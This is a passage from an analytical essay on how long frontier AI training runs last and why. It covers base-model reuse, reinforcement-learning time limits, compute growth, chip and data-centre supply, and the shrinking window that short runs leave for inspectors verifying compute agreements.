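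These experiments also changed only the size of the model. The case for waiting rests mainly on better methods and data, and there is less evidence on whether a model's weights can be kept when those change. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) is the closest example. It covers two models whose developers replaced the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones, after 20 trillion tokens of training. Recovering the original abilities took another 600 billion tokens for the smaller model and a trillion for the larger one, or 3 and 5 per cent of the original training, plus a later stage of more specialised training. The new models then matched the old ones across various benchmarks. So a developer can change a major component with relatively little extra training, at least in this case, but the change made the models more efficient, not more capable.

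The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes starting larger language models from the weights of smaller ones. The developers knew that the benefit tends to fade or reverse as training goes on, but thought that training long enough to reach that point would be too expensive anyway.

A developer might also be able to replace part of a model without retraining the rest. Sabry, Augenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Training*, split a 12-layer language model into two halves and trained each half separately, between frozen layers of a small pretrained model that kept the halves compatible. After they joined the halves and trained the whole model briefly, it matched a model trained in the ordinary way. They calculate that this could shorten training by a factor of 1.7, though this idealised estimate leaves out the time to prepare the small model. Total compute was 6 per cent higher.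 They suggest that developers could reuse trained parts in later models, but didn't test this.

### One base model, many releases

Frontier developers have found a simpler way to update a model, which is to keep its pretrained weights, known as the base model, and repeat the post-training with newer methods and more compute. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an outside analysis for SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. By their account, post-training and reinforcement learning produced all the gains in OpenAI's models for 18 months. OpenAI has not published these models' histories.

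On paper, a developer that replaced its base model after 18 months could pretrain the new one with about nine times the effective compute for the same money, since chips improve 1.49-fold a year and software threefold. OpenAI may not have freely chosen to reuse its base model, since Kourabi and Patel also say that the company had problems with pretraining, which it had fixed by January 2026. While OpenAI reused its model, Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from larger pretraining runs. But OpenAI kept up, so gains from post-training can make up for an ageing base model for at least a year and a half.

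Developers also update the base model itself through mid-training, in which the model goes back to predicting the next token, but on newer or more specialised text. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI uses mid-training to give its models a later knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Meta used a trillion tokens of mid-training for a recent coding model, and Kourabi and Patel expect that OpenAI uses five to ten times as many. That many tokens would be a substantial run in its own right, since Arcee AI pretrained Trinity Large on 17 trillion.

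### One long run or several short ones?

If every step that adjusts the same weights belongs to one run, the run that began with GPT-4o lasted 18 months plus the original pretraining, more than twice the eight-month limit. If each stage counts separately, OpenAI did one pretraining run and a series of shorter post-training runs, each of which may have been well within the limit.

Counting post-training separately from pretraining fits the theory better, because a developer can choose its methods and chips again for each new round of post-training but can't change the ones it used for pretraining. Mid-training is harder to classify, because it can use new data but is the same kind of work as pretraining and continues from the same weights.

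Measured run lengths depend heavily on the definition used. Epoch AI's list gives one run length for each model, and the trend based on it excludes fine-tuned models, so a reasoning model that OpenAI built on GPT-4o would be missing from the trend, however long its reinforcement learning took. OpenAI Five, which also went through many rounds of changes, is listed at its full 296 days, though Berner and colleagues say that it trained for only 180 of them. The rest of the time went on restarts and returning to earlier versions.

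Published compute figures can also leave out earlier training. Berner and colleagues point out that if they had restarted halfway through training, their published total would have excluded everything before the restart, although they would have used just as many chips.

### Why reinforcement learning takes calendar time

In pretraining, the text already exists, so developers can divide it among as many chips as they can link together. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material. It attempts a task, then a program or another model scores the result, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The next attempts should come from the adjusted weights, so the steps have to happen more or less in order. More chips allow more attempts at once, but they don't shorten a single long attempt by much.

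Taylor and Taylor (2026), in *Scaling to Long Horizons*, a talk by two founders of the reinforcement learning company General Reasoning, describe the usual remedy. Training starts on the attempts that have finished while others are still running. The unfinished attempts then come from weights that are slightly out of date, and in the company's experience a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. This gives a rough minimum for the length of the stage:

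minimum time = number of updates × time per attempt / acceptable lag

The table applies this to a stage of 1,000 updates, a round number chosen for illustration, and leaves out the time the updates take.

| Time per attempt | If training waits for each attempt | With a lag of eight updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 days | 21 hours |
| 1 hour | 6 weeks | 5 days |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 4 months |
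| 1 week | 19 years | 2.4 years |

The formula does not include the number of chips. For tasks that take an hour, the minimum is short, and the supply of chips is more likely to limit the speed of training. For tasks that take a day or more, waiting could take longer than all of pretraining. Taylor and Taylor expect some attempts to take weeks, which would leave the training chips idle. Kourabi and Patel make the same point about biology, where a single experiment can take days.

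Developers can get below this minimum by learning from unfinished attempts, as the OpenAI Five team did in 2019. Its games could last up to two hours, and at first the team waited for whole games to finish. By then the weights had changed thousands of times, and the data were often useless or harmful. So the team cut the games into pieces of about 30 seconds and trained a second output of the network to estimate how well the rest of the game would go. Taylor and Taylor recommend a similar estimate, from a "value model", for long tasks today. However, errors in the estimate become errors in the training. Developers can also score the separate steps of a task. Some updates don't have to wait for attempts to finish, because labs load new weights while attempts are still running, which can double the number of updates in the same time, according to Kourabi and Patel.

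Even where waiting isn't the problem, adding chips speeds up training less than proportionally. Berner and colleagues found that using eight times as much data per update, which took eight times the hardware, made early training only about 2.5 times as fast. If that relationship held throughout, finishing Rerun in one month instead of two would have taken almost five times as many chips. They suspect that the gain from more chips grows later in training, so the actual number is probably lower.

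Long tasks also teach a model little for the compute they use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that late in pretraining a model can learn about 3 bits of information from each token. A task that a model either passes or fails yields at most one bit, after perhaps 10,000 tokens of reasoning or, for the longest tasks, a million. Both figures are upper limits, and a bit about whether a plan worked may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a web comment. More chips can make up for this inefficiency, though not for the waiting time, because a thousand simultaneous attempts provide up to a thousand bits. The inefficiency lengthens training only when a developer runs out of chips.

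Little is known about how long reinforcement learning takes for frontier language models. The clearest figures are for game-playing systems from 2019. Rerun took 55 days, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, took 44 days according to Epoch AI. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5 per cent as much compute as its pretraining, and that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5 per cent. But a stage can take a long time on very little compute if it uses few chips or leaves them idle. Microsoft's reasoning model probably took three months at most for pretraining and everything after it. Taylor and Taylor don't say how long any of their own runs took.

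If long tasks set a minimum length for reinforcement learning, a developer can't avoid it by shortening pretraining. A fixed period of reinforcement learning delays the release, as a safety review does, but doesn't change the best length of the pretraining run. A developer might therefore spend three or four months on pretraining and the same on reinforcement learning, for a total of up to eight months, without either stage being too long.

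## What happens to training compute when runs stop getting longer?

Longer runs have been one of three sources of growth in training compute, along with more chips and faster chips. If runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow more slowly unless developers expand their clusters faster than before.

### How much of the growth came from longer runs

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each source, using large models published since 2018. The ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles of its estimates.

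| Source of growth | Factor per year | Range | Natural logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 0.525 | 41% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 0.344 | 27% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 0.425 | 33% |
| All three | 3.65 | | 1.294 | 100% |

The three factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Longer runs add 0.425 a year to the logarithm of training compute, out of a total of 1.294, so they account for about a third of the growth.

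The product, 3.65, is lower than the 4.17-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because the data for each factor come from different models. Epoch AI left out utilisation, which it could estimate for only 22 models. Utilisation seemed to improve about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for 7 per cent of the growth.

In newer figures, longer runs account for a smaller share of the growth in training compute. Since 2020, training compute has grown fivefold a year and run length 1.4-fold, so the share is ln 1.4 / ln 5, or 21 per cent.

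### The arithmetic of a stop

If run lengths stop growing and nothing else changes, training compute grows about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4) instead of 5-fold. Over three years it grows 46-fold instead of 125-fold, and developers would reach 125-fold about nine and a half months late. Using the older estimate that run length grows 1.53-fold a year, compute growth falls to 3.3-fold a year and the three-year increase to 35-fold.

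Epoch AI warns of such a slowdown after 2027, when its trend in run length reaches the limit. But the largest runs of known length since GPT-4 have lasted about three months, so the slowdown may have already started. The table compares the compute of the largest runs since GPT-4 with what it would be if compute had grown 5 or 3.6 times a year from GPT-4's level.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | At 5 times a year | At 3.6 times a year |
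|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | | |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 8.8 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| Mythos (rough estimate) | Apr 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.9 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

All three later models are closer to the slower line, and the whole series grew about 3.8-fold a year. Four models are too few to settle the matter, and the last figure is an outsider's guess that appears in Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. *My picture of the present in AI*, also on LessWrong, reaches the same number by assuming that Anthropic used the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for three months at 40 per cent utilisation. That estimate can't show that runs still last three months, because it assumes that length.

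### Did other models keep to the trend?

GPT-5 broke the trend by probably using less training compute than GPT-4.5. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Developers had been putting extra compute into post-training, which was still a small part of the total but growing perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon rival pretraining, and further growth would then raise total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and that training compute would return to its old trend, "though perhaps not for long".

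The evidence on GPT-6 is thin. *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた* (ずんこ。, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. If the chips were as fast as the GB200s that Microsoft used, 100,000 of them would do about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. To keep up with fivefold annual growth from GPT-4, the run would have needed about 730,000 of them by September 2026. "More than 100,000" could mean a much larger cluster, so a return to the trend is still possible.

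Nesov expects a 2028 model to use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP of training compute and a 2031 model to use 2.2 × 10^29. That means training compute would grow by a factor of 3.9 a year until 2028 and 2.2 a year after that.

### Making up the difference

To keep training compute growing fivefold a year with runs of constant length, a developer has to make its clusters 5 times as fast each year, instead of 3.6 times. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects growth of 4.6 times a year, which requires a $200 billion cluster by 2030 even if runs keep getting longer. If runs stop getting longer in 2027, making up for three years of 1.4-fold annual growth in run length would take a cluster 2.7 times as large, costing about $550 billion.

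If runs stop getting longer, a single site may not be enough to sustain fast growth in training compute. At its planned 3.7 million H100 equivalents, Meta's Hyperion would be 18.5 times as large as the cluster assumed for Mythos. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it will increase 13-fold in two years, which Hyperion could provide in a three-month run. If it grows 5-fold a year, it will increase 25-fold, which would take all of Hyperion for four months.

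A developer can also give a single run a larger share of the chips it already has. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. A three-month run can use at most a quarter of a year's chip-hours, so that share could rise only about 2.6-fold, compared with about sevenfold for an eight-month run. The table shows how long a developer starting from OpenAI's 2024 share could keep up fivefold growth before a run needed every research chip.

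| Yearly growth of research compute | Three-month runs | Eight-month runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 3 times | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
| 4 times | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |

These are upper limits, since a developer with no chips left for experiments would stop improving its methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that developers could keep up fivefold growth this way for one or two more years. At the time, it estimated from spending that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2 times a year. It has since used OpenAI's disclosures of electrical power to estimate that the company's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, which would let fivefold growth continue for much longer.

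Training across several sites lets a run use more chips than a single building could hold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google did it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects the largest clusters of 2030 to span several data centres too. Distributed training makes it easier for one run to use a larger share of the available chips, but it doesn't increase the total.

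### The supply of chips and buildings

In the long run, training compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

| What grows | Factor per year | Increase over three years | Time to grow tenfold |
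|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute since 2020 | 5 | 125-fold | 17 months |
| The same with constant run length | 3.6 | 46-fold | 22 months |
| Largest single site since August 2024 | 3.3 | 35-fold | 23 months |
| Chips sold | 2.5 | 16-fold | 30 months |
| Better chips, with constant spending | 1.49 | 3.3-fold | 5.8 years |

For a few years, the leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world's stock grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the world would have to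 more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

New data centres also take time to build, and Epoch AI finds that developers can complete a gigawatt-scale one in about 2.1 years. Build times range from just over one year to about 3.6, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). xAI aimed to bring Colossus 2 to a gigawatt in 12 months, the shortest schedule among five such projects that Quartz (2026) listed for completion in 2026. Epoch AI infers these dates from satellite images, permits and company statements, so they are approximate.

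Larger projects take longer because they face slower bottlenecks. Epoch AI estimates that a company spending $10 billion to $30 billion needs two to three years, partly to build power plants. At around $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, the gap between planning a project and using the result.

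The delays accumulate if investors wait for the returns on one expansion before they pay for the next. Suppose three successive tenfold expansions, starting now, take two, three and four years. Compute then grows 3.2-fold a year during the first, 2.2-fold during the second and 1.8-fold during the third. Using its own figures, Epoch AI concluded that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

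The size of this effect is uncertain. The same analysis gives eight months per tenfold increase in one place and a year in another, with four months as a possibility. Its date for Hyperion, late 2029 or 2030, is two years later than Epoch AI's current estimate. The size of the largest site has so far doubled every seven months, but the June 2026 list behind that figure had no site larger than today's Colossus 2 due before October 2027. Growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would be slower, at about 2.2-fold a year.

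### Why slower progress loosens the limit

If progress slows, developers gain less by waiting, so the best run gets longer. The extra time makes up for some of the lost progress.

If software progress slowed from threefold to twofold a year, the best run on a fixed budget would lengthen from 8.0 months to 11.0. A developer whose runs were already at the 8-month limit could then train for 37 per cent longer on the same cluster. But that gain happens only once, while the slowdown reduces effective compute by a further factor of 1.5 every year, so the longer run would offset about nine months of the slowdown. If chips stopped improving and software continued at threefold, the best run would be 10.9 months, and the gain would again offset about nine months of the loss.

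Slower growth in rivals' compute also lengthens the best run. In the illustration of a race against a moving frontier, the best run would lengthen from 4.4 months to 6.0 if rivals' training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. Slower compute growth may also slow software progress, because companies would have fewer chips for experiments, and that would lengthen the best run further.

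The feedback also works in the other direction. If software progress sped up to tenfold a year, the fixed-budget limit would fall to 4.4 months, leaving developers little room to get more compute by lengthening a three-month run.

### Less time to inspect a run

Short runs on huge clusters leave inspectors and testers little time to act during training. Grok 3 was the first model known to use more than 10^26 FLOP. If an agreement banned runs above that level, a developer at 40 per cent utilisation would exceed the limit after the following times:

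| Cluster, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 4 weeks |
| 1.5 million (Colossus 2) | 46 hours |

An inspector who visited Colossus 2 once a month could miss the whole run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests "compute accounting", in which data centres keep a registry of what their chips do. Inspectors check the registry, partly by rerunning some of the recorded work, and work out whether the missing chip-hours would be enough for a banned run. This can reveal a violation afterwards, but to stop one in progress, the interval between checks would have to be shorter than the times in the table.

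A secret run would probably be slower, because its developers would have to spread it over small sites or use few chips. One site with 5,000 H100s would need 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, but twenty such sites working together perfectly could do it in four weeks, so the same study says governments may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Shorter runs also leave less time for testers who examine a model halfway through training to find a danger and persuade the developer to stop. They would have four months in an eight-month run but only six weeks in a three-month run.
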